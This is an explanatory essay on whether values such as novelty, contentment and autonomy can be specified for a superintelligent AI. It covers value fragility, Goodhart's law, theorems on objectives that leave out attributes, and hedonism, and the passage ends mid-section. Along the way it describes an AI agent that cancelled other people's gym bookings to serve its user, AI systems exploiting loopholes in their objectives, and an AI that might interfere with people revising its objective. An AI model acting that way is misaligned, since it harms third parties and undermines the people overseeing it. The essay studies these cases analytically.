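# Can boredom, felt satisfaction and autonomy be specified as goals for a superintelligent AI?

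## What it means to specify a human value for an AI

Specifying a human value for an AI means giving it a goal that matches something people care about closely enough that pursuing the goal brings about what they wanted. Some values are easy to name but hard to define precisely. For example, people dislike endless repetition, want their lives to feel good, and want to run those lives themselves.

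Suppose a woman asks a very powerful AI for "a happy life". The AI works out which meals, company and music keep her most content, and arranges them. It also decides where she lives and what work she does, because its decisions improve her mood more than her own do. Her days are much the same. She didn't ask for variety or for the chance to make her own choices, and the AI provides neither.

People disagree about how bad this result is and how to avoid it, especially when the AI is a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Some think one missing value can ruin the whole outcome, while others think nothing is missing if the woman really feels content. Some expect a capable AI to infer the unstated part from what people say and do, and others would rather keep enough control to correct the AI along the way.

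### Objectives and utility functions

An objective is the measure of success that an AI acts on, whether a programmer wrote it or the system learned it. An optimiser is a system that chooses whatever action scores highest on its objective. Real software fits this description only loosely, and how well advanced AI will fit it is an open question. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* examines one argument that it will fit, according to which we should expect general-purpose AI systems to behave as if they maximised expected utility.

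A utility function is a formal version of an objective. It assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. Since an action rarely guarantees an outcome, the optimiser multiplies each number by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

Here A is an action, O is a possible outcome, and EU is expected utility. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives an example in which your sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death has utility 0. She lives with probability 0.9 if she is given penicillin and 0.3 if she is not, so these are also the expected utilities of the two actions, and the optimiser gives her penicillin.

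The utility function in this case does not mention penicillin. Your sister's life has terminal value, meaning you want it for its own sake, while penicillin has instrumental value, meaning you want it only for what it leads to. If you came to believe that penicillin would kill her, you would stop wanting it, but the utility function would not change.

How to specify variety as a goal depends on why people value it. If they want variety only because it keeps them content, an optimiser that maximises contentment will supply it until it finds a better way to keep them content. If they want variety for its own sake, it needs its own term in the utility function. As a toy example, suppose the utility of a life is the person's average contentment on a scale from 0 to 10. A varied, self-chosen life that scores 8 then ranks below a monotonous, managed one that scores 8.1, however much variety and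 choice the AI removed to gain the extra 0.1.

People don't only want states of their own minds, so scoring contentment can miss what they want. The same essay gives the example of a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck. She wanted her son to live, and merely believing him alive would not have been enough. A wish to run one's own life may likewise be about who in fact makes the decisions, in which case feeling in charge would not satisfy it.

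### Boredom, satisfaction and autonomy

"Boredom" can mean two different things, felt boredom and novelty value. *The Unengaged Mind* (2012), by the psychologist John Eastwood and colleagues, defines felt boredom as "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity", and attributes it to a failure to engage attention with anything, inside the mind or outside it. A traveller waiting at a departure gate with a dead phone, who has already read every poster, is bored in this sense. Novelty value is a preference, held for its own sake, for a life that doesn't repeat itself. Someone who spent a perfect holiday in one village, but goes somewhere else the next year although she expects to enjoy it slightly less, is acting on novelty value.

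Either can occur without the other. A pill might cure the traveller's boredom without changing anything at the departure gate. A gambler can play a slot machine all night without getting bored, then regret the sameness of it in the morning.

Affective welfare is the part of wellbeing that consists in how life feels from moment to moment, such as the pleasure of a warm bath or the pain of a toothache. It includes felt satisfaction, the experience of contentment. This experience differs from the judgment that one's life is going well, which a new parent awake at four in the morning may sincerely make while feeling wretched. Happiness researchers do not always separate the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, psychologists in this field usually understand happiness as contentment or life satisfaction, and have yet to make their conceptual distinctions clear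 enough.

A person has autonomy when they direct their life by their own choices. A man who takes a job his parents warned him against, and ends up a little poorer as a result, may still be glad that he chose for himself.

### What boredom and satisfaction are worth on three theories of wellbeing

Wellbeing, in the philosophical sense, is what is good for a person in itself. Wealth, an example from the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), is good for someone only as a means. Theories of wellbeing fall into three families: hedonism, desire satisfaction and objective list theories. A case made famous by John Rawls and retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how they differ over repetition. A brilliant Harvard mathematician knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns.

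Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, so they will ask how the counting feels. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *AI Wellbeing*, most hedonists include a wide range of unpleasant experiences under "pain", even itching, so felt boredom clearly counts too. On the simplest version, Jeremy Bentham's, boredom is bad in proportion to its intensity and duration. Felt satisfaction counts in full toward wellbeing. But repetition that nobody minds does not reduce it, so a hedonist has no basic reason to prefer an AI that varies the mathematician's days over one that alters her brain so that sameness stops bothering her.

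Bentham's arithmetic implies that the life of a barely sentient oyster, with only faint pleasures, would be better than eighty years of fulfilling human life if it lasted long enough. Many people reject this conclusion and say they would refuse the oyster's life however long it lasted. Others accept it, and the encyclopedia does not treat the case as a refutation.

On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. If the mathematician's desire to count grass is an informed one, then counting grass is the best life for her, however monotonous it is. Novelty and felt satisfaction improve a person's life only to the extent that she wants them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the philosopher Fred Feldman's example of Stoicus, who wants peace and quiet rather than sensory pleasure, gets it, and seems to do well.

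Desire theories owe much of their popularity to economics. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, so economists built utility functions from preferences, which they could infer from choices. Using a utility function does not commit anyone to a desire theory, since U(O) could also represent pleasure or knowledge. Nor does it settle which desires should count. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving for itself every morning, with severe suffering for anyone who goes without. If wellbeing were simply the sum of satisfied desires, taking up the drug would improve your life. An AI maximising that sum could raise its score very easily by getting people addicted. Desire theorists can respond by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or to the desires one would have if fully informed, but these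 are much harder to observe than the choices people make.

Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Autonomy, understood as living one's own life in an informed and reflective way, can also go on the list, and a theorist who thought variety good in itself could add that. The mathematician is then missing a great deal, however content she is, and felt satisfaction is at most one good among several. Critics call such theories élitist, and some defenders adopt a hybrid instead, on which an item on the list benefits a person only if she also enjoys it or wants it. Variety would then be good for most people but not for the mathematician, who neither enjoys it nor wants it.

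For most practical purposes, nobody has to choose between these theories today. As Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) explain in *No Easy Eutopia*, money, education and health help people on all of them, and the objective goods people say they want mostly make life feel better as well. They argue that this agreement is a contingent fact about our world, and that it would probably break down for a civilisation able to design beings as it liked. It could fill the future with "happiness machines" that live in bliss without autonomy or growth. On hedonism, that might be close to the best possible use of resources, while on an objective list theory it might lose almost everything of value. The theories disagree in the same way, though less sharply, about the woman with the managed life. A health minister can do her job without choosing between them, but it is much less clear that someone who sets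 the objective of a superintelligence can.

### Three senses of "specify"

People who ask whether we can specify boredom or autonomy for an AI may be asking for quite different things.

One way to specify a value is to write a definition of it. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, shows how this tends to go wrong. He imagines a device, the Outcome Pump, that brings about any outcome you can describe to it. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you define your goal as getting her far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body a long way from the centre. You forbid explosions, and she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each patch rules out only the disaster you have just thought of. Besides her survival, you also cared about her health, her state of mind, and whether she would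 see her family again.

Yudkowsky grants that some finite description of human values would cover every judgment a person would make, and claims only that it would not be short. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and calls a complete utility function impossible, because the variables that matter interact and no physical computer could evaluate all their combinations. This argument seems too quick, since a function can score outcomes as they come up without having scored every outcome in advance. His point about measuring and weighing criteria is harder to answer. Even a shopper with a fixed list of 24 criteria could not say exactly how elegant or how safe a product is, or whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or one and a half times as much. Anyone who put "variety" and "comfort" into a formula would face the same question about how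 much weight to give each.

"Specify" can also mean pointing to a source from which the AI can learn the value. Yudkowsky's example is the wish "do what I should wish for", which he considers safe only with a genie that already shares the wisher's standards of judgment. Pointing to a source avoids having to define the value, but someone still has to choose the source. The amount of repetition people choose, the amount they say they want in a survey, and the amount they would want after long reflection can all differ.

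Finally, specifying a value requires verifying that the AI has the value you meant it to have. Even with a correct definition and a well-chosen source, training may have produced something else that looks similar. An AI that asks before it decides things for you may do so because its objective gives weight to your choosing, or because asking has earned it high scores. Its behavior is the same in both cases until asking no longer earns high scores. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky draws a related distinction. He writes that his argument concerns the goals an AI would need to have, and that he never meant that a superintelligence would be unable to understand or predict human values.

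### How current language models get their goals

A large language model is an artificial neural network that produces text in response to text. Developers begin by pretraining it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing, rather than writing out its objective as a list of human values. Heylighen argues that models absorb human values along with knowledge during pretraining, without anyone having to state those values. This is plausible for boredom, because people have complained about it in print for centuries. But a model can predict these complaints without acting to prevent boredom, and Heylighen himself thinks the real difficulty is getting models to apply the values they have learned.

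Further training then shapes how the model behaves. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

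The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people really want. Heylighen cites Goodhart's law, by which an indicator becomes less reliable the more people use it as a target, as when teachers drill pupils for the test. A rater who compares two answers on a screen can also tell that one is dull, but not that following such answers for ten years would make life monotonous.

Developers also write documents describing in ordinary prose how a model should behave. Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has published a Model Spec. The companies use these documents to produce training examples and to judge answers. This combines a written definition with a learned one. The developer may write that the model should respect the user's autonomy, and the model learns what "autonomy" covers largely from the human writing it trained on.

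### Why people leave these values unstated

A woman who asks a friend to help her be happier does not need to add that she wants her days to vary or that she wants to keep choosing her own job, because ordinary life meets or protects these values. The friend will run out of ideas or get bored too, and has no power to decide where she lives. She can decline the help if it becomes stifling, and if her days become monotonous, her own boredom will push her to change something. A superintelligence, however, might never tire of an arrangement that scores well, and might be able to quiet the restlessness that would otherwise have made her leave.

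Specifying a value also relies on shared understanding. *AIs as Modern Genies*, published in September 2026 by the security researchers Schneier and Raghavan, describes an AI agent that got its user into a full gym class by finding a way to cancel other people's reservations. No human assistant would have needed a warning against that. Schneier and Raghavan conclude that AI does not yet grasp the caveats people leave unsaid because any ordinary person would know them. The gym case does not quite establish this, because the agent may have had enough information to predict that the other members would object, but given their objections no weight.

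The speaker may also be unable to state the caveat. Yudkowsky observes that people do not consider the plans they would most hate, which is why "get my mother out of the building" sounds like a safe request. Heylighen holds that most of our values are implicit, meaning that we rely on them without being aware of it, and *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes the attempt to uncover them as error-prone archaeology. More human text might solve the problem if the AI only lacked context, but if people do not know all their own values, no questionnaire will produce the full list beforehand, and people may discover some of them only after an AI has acted against them.

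## The view that leaving out one value ruins the outcome

If people cannot list everything they value, any list they give an AI will be incomplete. Yudkowsky argued in the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that a single missing value can make the future worthless. The general claim, now called value fragility, is that strongly optimising slightly wrong values produces an outcome worth almost nothing by the right ones.

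Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose loss would ruin the outcome on its own, and the first he names is boredom. He does not think every omission would do this. An AI that overlooked people's fondness for cinnamon would presumably leave them a decent future with less cinnamon in it. His claim is also about an AI that permanently controls everything, whereas a scheduling assistant that gave no weight to variety could do only limited harm.

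### Three values an AI could leave out

*Value is Fragile* describes a mind with almost all of human morality but no dislike of repetition. This mind finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach, because repeating the best experience gives the highest total score. If the best possible evening scores 9.2 and the next best 9.1, a thousand copies of the best one score 9,200 and any mixture scores less, though most people would still choose a mixture.

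The mind here does not value novelty. The feeling of boredom need not be involved, since an experience good enough to replay forever would hardly include being tired of it, and so nobody living through the replay would complain.

Requiring that every moment feel new would not prevent repetition, as Yudkowsky's next case shows. He describes a mind whose objective includes the right feelings but does not require them to refer to anything real. It feels that it is making an important discovery, finding the perfect lover or helping a friend when none of these things is happening. It would also feel that it was meeting one astonishing novelty after another while repeating itself.

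If the designers instead specify only facts about the outside world, such as real discoveries and real variety, the result could be a machine that keeps making discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, because its objective gives no weight to subjective experience. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether such a machine is possible, because consciousness still confuses him. If it is, leaving subjective experience out of a specification of novelty and autonomy is as serious a flaw as specifying nothing else.

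Yudkowsky says he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he could not understand, but he argues that it would come about only if whoever controlled the resources cared about there being sentient, varied, enjoyable lives. This is his answer to readers who find the view parochial and think that minds quite unlike ours might build something wonderful by their own standards. He does not expect intelligence alone to produce that concern. He does not expect it to produce boredom either, because an efficient optimiser needs only a limited amount of exploration before it settles on the best option it has found. Once an AI that does not value novelty is in control, nothing is left that would act to restore that value.

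### Why the remaining values do not supply the missing one

In another essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky argues that human values can be separated like this because of how they evolved. Natural selection favours genes by a single criterion, the number of copies they leave. An animal could in principle pursue that same goal, and eat only because it had worked out that food leads to offspring. But no brain had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. A much simpler brain can still seek out things that taste good, even if it cannot foresee that a child who eats fat now will live through the winter.

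Natural selection gave animals brains that reward what tended to lead to reproduction among their ancestors, such as eating, having sex and finding things out. When some of these animals later became able to plan, they planned how to get more of the rewards. People seek these rewards even when doing so no longer helps them reproduce, which is why they use contraception and eat chocolate. In Yudkowsky's phrase, one goal "splintered into a thousand shards of desire", and he counts the taste for novelty as one of them.

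If this history is right, an AI could not work out all human values from any single one of them. Someone who knew only that people like sugar, sex and status could not deduce that they hate hearing the same song all day.

The history supports the claim that human values are many and hard to list, but it is much weaker evidence that losing one of them would be a disaster. A man who loses his sense of smell loses a real source of pleasure, yet his life usually still has a great deal of value. To show that leaving out one value ruins the outcome, we also need to know what an optimiser does to a value missing from its objective, and how much else of value is lost as a result.

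### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law predicts that a measure will fail once it becomes a target, though it may have worked well until then. Contentment is a fair guide to variety in the lives people lead today, because people whose days are all alike tend to get bored. An AI that picked the most contented of these lives would probably pick one with some variety. But if the AI could also alter people's brains, it could produce lives that are extremely contented and entirely repetitive, so contentment would no longer be a guide to variety.

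*An Even Deeper Atheism*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes how this version of the law, known as extremal Goodhart, could support value fragility. The right values and slightly wrong ones may agree well across familiar options, but a stronger optimiser searches a much larger space of options. If the agreement breaks down there, a top score on the wrong values is no evidence of a good score on the right ones. The result should then be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worth roughly nothing. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down.

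### A theorem about omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains one kind of error, leaving out things a person values. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility rises with each of them. The AI's proxy objective includes only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L. The AI can reach any state s that satisfies C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a function that rises whenever any attribute rises. This constraint works like a budget, so once it is used up, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

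They prove that if the AI settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out will be at its minimum. Suppose the proxy leaves out variety, and variety is still slightly above its minimum in the final state. The AI could then reduce variety, use the freed resources to increase contentment, and get a higher score, so that state was not final. This happens even if the AI has no aversion to variety, as long as it has another use for the resources that variety requires.

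Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the result may not even be bad, and their example helps show why. A service recommends posts to its users, and its designer cares about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four levels, and the squares of the levels can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

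Suppose, for example, that the service starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and community wellbeing at 7 each, for a total of 16, and that no attribute can fall below zero. As the optimiser shifts resources into revenue and engagement, the total rises to its maximum of 20, when all four levels are 5, and then falls. At the end, revenue and engagement are each at about 7.07, diversity and community wellbeing are at zero, and the total is about 14.1. The designer is worse off than at the start, but the total is less than a third below its maximum.

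A further theorem gives conditions for unlimited loss. Name any level of utility, however low. The optimiser will end up below it if two things hold: pushing the world far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level, and some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is typical of cases where each attribute matters more the scarcer it becomes. As an illustration, let contentment and variety always add up to zero, and let each contribute −e^(−x) to utility, where x is its level:

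| Contentment | Variety | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −148.4 |

An optimiser that maximises contentment moves down the table. It helps at first and then does more and more damage.

Utility in this illustration is a plain sum, so a disaster does not require values to multiply together, but it does require an attribute that can get very bad. Variety has a floor, because no life can be more repetitive than a single experience replayed forever. The theorem is a good reason to expect an optimiser that does not value novelty to push variety to that floor whenever more variety would mean less of what it does value. How bad life is at the floor depends on the person's utility function, which the model takes as given. The mathematics therefore cannot establish Yudkowsky's judgment that the replay is worthless, which has to be assumed separately.

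The argument also depends on assuming that more variety always means less of something else. This assumption fits badly while people still need some variety to stay content, but it fits better once the AI can keep them content without it.

### Remedies within the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can still benefit from an AI that optimizes an incomplete proxy. One way is to forbid the AI to change any attribute that the proxy leaves out, so that any rise in the proxy is a real gain. This requires holding fixed many attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain hard.

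The person can also keep revising the proxy. The sensitivity of an attribute is the utility gained from a little more of it, per unit of budget. At each step she puts the J most sensitive attributes into the proxy and lets the AI improve those. As variety becomes scarce, its sensitivity rises, and at some point she swaps it into the proxy. Under certain conditions, every step makes her better off. The AI must change the world slowly compared with the time she takes to react, and it must not interfere with her ability to change the proxy. It must also be efficient, meaning that it gives up variety only where it gets something in exchange. An inefficient AI might destroy a great deal of variety for a minute gain in contentment, and her safest choice would be to switch it off immediately.

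Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state in the model, but only if both sets of assumptions hold at once. Boredom also raises a practical problem, because an AI that dulled a person's boredom to make her more content would remove the signal she needs to revise the proxy.

### Multiplying and adding

How much value is lost when a future lacks novelty depends on how values combine. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. They set the value of extinction at 0 and use gambles to measure the value of other futures. A future is half as good as a better one if you would be indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble with a 50% chance of the better future and a 50% chance of extinction.

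In their toy model, each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1, all equally likely, so the average factor is 0.5. A future's value is the product of its factors, so with five factors the mean is (1/2)^5, or about 0.03. Three quarters of futures score below 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores above 0.48.

A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on novelty has an average score of 0.73, but the product of its scores is only 0.033. If novelty had also scored 0.9, the average would have been 0.9 and the product 0.59. The lack of novelty therefore lowers the value by 19 percent when we average and by 94 percent when we multiply. Multiplying also gives a future that scores 0.7 on every factor a value of 0.17, about five times that of the future that scores low only on novelty.

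The pessimism about futures in general also depends on multiplying the factors rather than averaging them. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of a best feasible one. If we take the one-in-a-thousand future as the best feasible, about 1.5 percent of futures in their five-factor model are mostly great. If we average the same five random factors and set the benchmark the same way, about 69 percent are.

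Their case for multiplying rests mainly on examples. A future of happy, free clones seems to fall far short of the ideal, and so does one of diverse, happy, engineered drones. They also describe people whose lives go well in every way except that they have chronic pain or severe depression, and suggest that these people's overall wellbeing may be much closer to that of a typical life than to that of an exceptionally good one. This seems right, and it counts against simple averaging. But a typical life is worth a lot, and many people with chronic pain would disagree that their friendships and work are worth a twentieth of what they would otherwise be.

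Under the definition in terms of gambles, someone who multiplies should be indifferent between the happy, repetitive future for certain and a gamble with about a 6 percent chance of the happy, varied one and a 94 percent chance of extinction. Someone who averages would want at least an 81 percent chance of the varied future. The right number is uncertain, but accepting 6 percent reflects a very strong view about the importance of variety.

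Different values may also combine in different ways. Plausibly, nothing in a life is good for the person living it unless the life contains some experience, in which case removing all experience would remove all the other value too. Variety seems less likely to be a precondition. A man who has eaten the same breakfast and walked the same hills for forty years may have had a very good life. His life is far more varied than Yudkowsky's single experience on repeat, which may horrify even people who see nothing wrong with the man's routine. Still, the claim that losing all experience ruins everything seems easier to defend than the same claim about novelty.

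### How small a small error is

Value fragility is a claim about slightly wrong values, and "slightly" can mean several things. One meaning is that the AI's score for every policy it could follow is within ε of the right score. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that the AI then chooses a policy at most 2ε worse than the best one, because it can overrate its choice by at most ε and underrate the best policy by at most ε. If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss is at most 0.1, however capable the AI is. The guarantee does not hold if the error is small only on the tested cases.

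If values multiply, leaving out novelty is a large error that can look small in testing. A proxy made from the other four factors gives the repetitive future a score of 0.66, when the correct score is 0.033. But nearly all ordinary lives contain a fair amount of variety, so the proxy might rank them much as the correct values would.

Giving novelty too little weight is far less dangerous than giving it none. Let contentment c and novelty n share a budget, so that c + n = 1, and let the value of a life be c × n. The best life has half of each. An AI that maximises c × n^w, where w is the weight it gives to novelty, does as follows:

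| Weight w | Novelty chosen | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 11 percent |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 67 percent |
| 0 | 0 | all of it |

Even when values multiply, an AI that gives novelty half the weight it should loses only about a ninth of the value. Including novelty in the objective matters much more than getting its weight exactly right. This is relevant to Katja Grace's observation, reported by Carlsmith, that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways of having slightly different values, since each one removes a value entirely.

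The table assumes that the AI means the same thing by novelty as people do. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues drop assumptions of this kind in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026). They report that Neth, reviewing Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem in 2026, found that it covers too narrow a range of proxies, because a proxy can respond to every attribute and still go wrong by doing so too simply. They then identify a condition under which some proxies that depend on every attribute are still catastrophic, meaning that they drive human value to its minimum as the AI's power grows.

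Their simplest model has a finite number of possible world states. Before deployment, researchers ensure that the AI's values differ from human values on no more than a given share of these states. If humans regard no state as perfect, a single disagreement can be catastrophic. In their example, a railway junction has two switches and so four possible settings. The AI agrees with humans about three of them but gives the top score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. If humans regard some states as perfect, a catastrophic AI must underrate all of them and overrate the worst state. With 1,000 states, 200 of them perfect, it would have to be wrong about at least 201.

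So people who would be fully satisfied with many different outcomes are safer than people who are hard to please. Moorhouse and MacAskill call moral views that differ in this way "easygoing" and "fussy", and they conclude that most plausible views are fussy. On many of them, for example, a future is near-best only if almost all available resources go to one very specific kind of use.

Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass the researchers' test, but they do not estimate how often training would produce one. It would be surprising if training accidentally produced an AI that shared human judgments about everything except whether train crashes are desirable.

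In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about human preferences an objective has to contain. They compare two robots. One runs on a random, untrained network, so it falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and maximises a random score, so it may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. A very capable AI with an uninformative objective is therefore much worse than a useless one. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable AI is safe only if its objective contains impractically many bits of information about what people want. This holds whether somebody wrote the objective by hand or a system learned it from people's choices, since data can't convey more bits than it contains.

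This is probably the most direct formal support for Yudkowsky's broader thesis, but it covers only fixed objectives that judge outcomes alone. Marklund and colleagues have in mind settings where nearly all possible outcomes are worth close to nothing, which is again a value judgment assumed at the start. They also observe that most known cases of AI systems exploiting loopholes in their objectives have been benign, and prove that limiting an AI's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes.

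### Strength of optimisation, reflection and rival AIs

The closer an AI's values are to ours, the harder it has to optimise before the difference does serious damage. An AI that cared only about paperclips would be of little use to anyone even if it optimised only weakly. An AI that wants people to be content but does not value novelty, and can only recommend books and arrange holidays, will probably still offer variety, since its user would otherwise get bored. The omission begins to matter when the AI can redesign the user's whole life or brain.

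Some researchers therefore hope to build AIs that stop well short of the maximum. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some existing way of acting, and penalises the AI for departing from that way of acting. It proves that the proxy gain minus the penalty is a lower bound on the true gain. But the bound may never rise above zero, for example when every improvement requires situations that the existing way of acting never reaches. An AI that stays close to how people live now will preserve the variety in their lives, but it may not be able to do much else for them.

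Two people with different tastes might come to share the same values after enough thought. Fragility would set them against each other only if their values still differed and even small differences were disastrous. Carlsmith notes that a decent number of people, including friends of his, endorse futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless, such as optimal experiences repeated forever, or experience machines, which give people wonderful experiences with no contact with reality. If they would still endorse these futures on reflection, and if value is as fragile as the argument implies, then their ideal future would be worth as little to Yudkowsky as one run by a misaligned AI.

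Carlsmith calls the idea that everybody's values converge a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. The evolutionary premise makes it harder to defend, because a messy history may well have left people with slightly different values. He also points out the absurd implication that, if any small difference is fatal, you could not trust even yourself with the future after reading a book that had changed you a little. Carlsmith does not accept this, and he thinks that a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values are survivable even under very strong optimisation, and the general form of value fragility, which says that any small difference is fatal, is too strong. The narrower claim that losing certain values would be fatal could still be true.

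Yudkowsky, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, thinks nothing would push an AI that doesn't value novelty to start valuing it on reflection. An AI with a false belief makes wrong predictions and finds out, but an AI with an odd utility function can keep pursuing it without any such correction. Anyone who believes in moral facts that every sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and act on will disagree.

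It may also matter whether one AI shapes the future or many do. Competition alone does not make AIs value novelty, and if none of them do, dividing the world between them produces many repetitive regions instead of one. The regions might differ from each other, which matters to someone who cares about diversity across humanity as a whole, but each inhabitant would still live the same day again and again. Suppose instead that a few of those in power do value novelty and control a tenth of all resources. If the value of separate regions adds up, roughly a tenth of the achievable value survives, which is a terrible loss but much more than almost nothing. Those who value novelty could also trade for more, since an AI that is indifferent to variety may be willing to supply it in return for little. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention trade and compromise as one way society might reach a good future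 even if the target is narrow.

Carlsmith's friends would make the more basic reply that the repeated experience is not worthless. By assumption, it is the best experience the AI could find, and whoever is having it does not want it to stop. If what matters is how life feels, adding novelty to the objective would make things slightly worse, because less good experiences would replace some of those moments.

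## The view that how life feels is all that matters

Anyone who thinks the repeated experience is worth having can appeal to hedonism. Bentham refused to rank pleasures by their source, so for him a children's game that gives more pleasure than poetry is worth more. Real discoveries and friends still matter to a hedonist, but only for the experiences they lead to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that hedonists think winning a Nobel Prize makes a life go better by causing pleasure.

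This view rests on the idea that nothing can be good or bad for a person if it makes no difference to her consciousness. Suppose two scientists' lives feel exactly alike, but one makes real discoveries while the other lives in a computer simulation and only seems to make them. Most people think the first has the better life. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), reply that the first scientist does more for the rest of the world, which is a moral reason to prefer her life but does not make it better for her.

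On this view, boredom is just another bad feeling. The philosopher David Pearce, who starts from a similar position, argues in *The Hedonistic Imperative* for using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He proposes "gradients of bliss", in which experiences still vary, but only from good to better, and people can still act on the difference. A dull afternoon might then feel pleasant and an interesting one wonderful.

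### One property to aim at

A theory of wellbeing does not yet tell an AI what to do, because it does not say how to weigh one life against another. Classical utilitarians add lives together. With hedonism, that gives the objective

U(O) = Σ ∫ hᵢ(t) dt

where hᵢ(t) is how good mind i feels at time t, with negative numbers for bad feelings. The integral adds up each mind's moments, and the sum adds up the minds.

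Variety and autonomy do not appear in the formula. If a woman hates having her life managed, h falls, and the AI has a reason either to stop managing her or to stop her hating it. This view is attractive to anyone worried about forgetting an item on a long list of values, because the designers have to identify only one property, felt quality, and can leave out everything else on purpose. They would still need a way to measure felt quality, which is a separate problem.

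### Removing boredom

The essay *Wireheading Done Right* argues for wireheading, which means altering the brain's reward system to be happy all the time. This is difficult because the brain counteracts pleasure. Each dose of a drug has less effect than the one before, and the brain then reacts in the opposite direction, so too much of something calming leads to anxiety and too much of a stimulant leads to low mood. Over the long run, people drift back towards their usual level of happiness.

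Electrical stimulation of the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward circuit, apparently avoids both effects, and the pleasure does not fade. Mice with access to it go without food and sleep. According to the essay, some people also stimulate themselves compulsively when they are suffering, but they can generally leave it alone when they already feel good.

The essay's description of methamphetamine suggests what people might do if a pleasant activity never became dull. During a binge, users often repeat a single enjoyable task for tens of hours. Today this is disastrous even by hedonist standards, because they neglect their health and work and later feel terrible. But a superintelligence could feed them, protect them and prevent the crash. A hedonist would then have no reason to keep boredom, since people would no longer need it to make them stop.

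She might still want some variety for a while. *Wireheading Done Right* recommends combining wireheading with a systematic exploration of possible states of consciousness, which could reveal pleasures better than any we know. An AI using the formula above would also explore to find better pleasures, until it settled on the best it had found.

### One blissful experience repeated everywhere

Suppose such an AI has finished searching and controls a fixed supply of energy. Each kind of experience produces a certain amount of pleasure per joule. If one kind produces more than any other, the AI maximizes total pleasure by spending all the energy on that kind.

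An AI maximizing pleasure would favor the minds that produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, which may not be those with the most intense experiences. Say an ecstatic human mind produces 100 units of pleasure a second on 20 watts, and a much simpler mind produces 1 unit a second on a tenth of a watt. The human mind produces 5 units per joule and the simple one 10. The AI would therefore fill the universe with simple minds and treat existing people, however happy, as an inefficient use of energy.

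A hedonist can accept the repetition that many readers take as a refutation, because no copy feels it. If the thousandth run of an experience is exactly like the first, it contains no memory of the other runs. Each mind therefore has a wonderful experience that seems to be happening for the first time. Only someone observing all the copies together could notice the monotony, and the universe described contains no such person.

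This is a good answer to the worry that the inhabitants would be bored, but not to the view that variety is valuable even if nobody misses it. Someone who holds that view may agree with the hedonist on all the facts and still disagree about what is valuable.

Replacing existing people is harder to accept, but it follows from adding up wellbeing across lives, not from hedonism about wellbeing alone. A hedonist could tell the AI to make existing people feel as good as possible and to create nobody new. Each of them might still end up repeating a single experience, but at least they would not be replaced.

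### Whether a second copy adds anything

The case for filling the universe with copies assumes that a second identical experience counts in addition to the first. In *Quantity of experience*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences (a view he calls Duplication) or share one (Unification).

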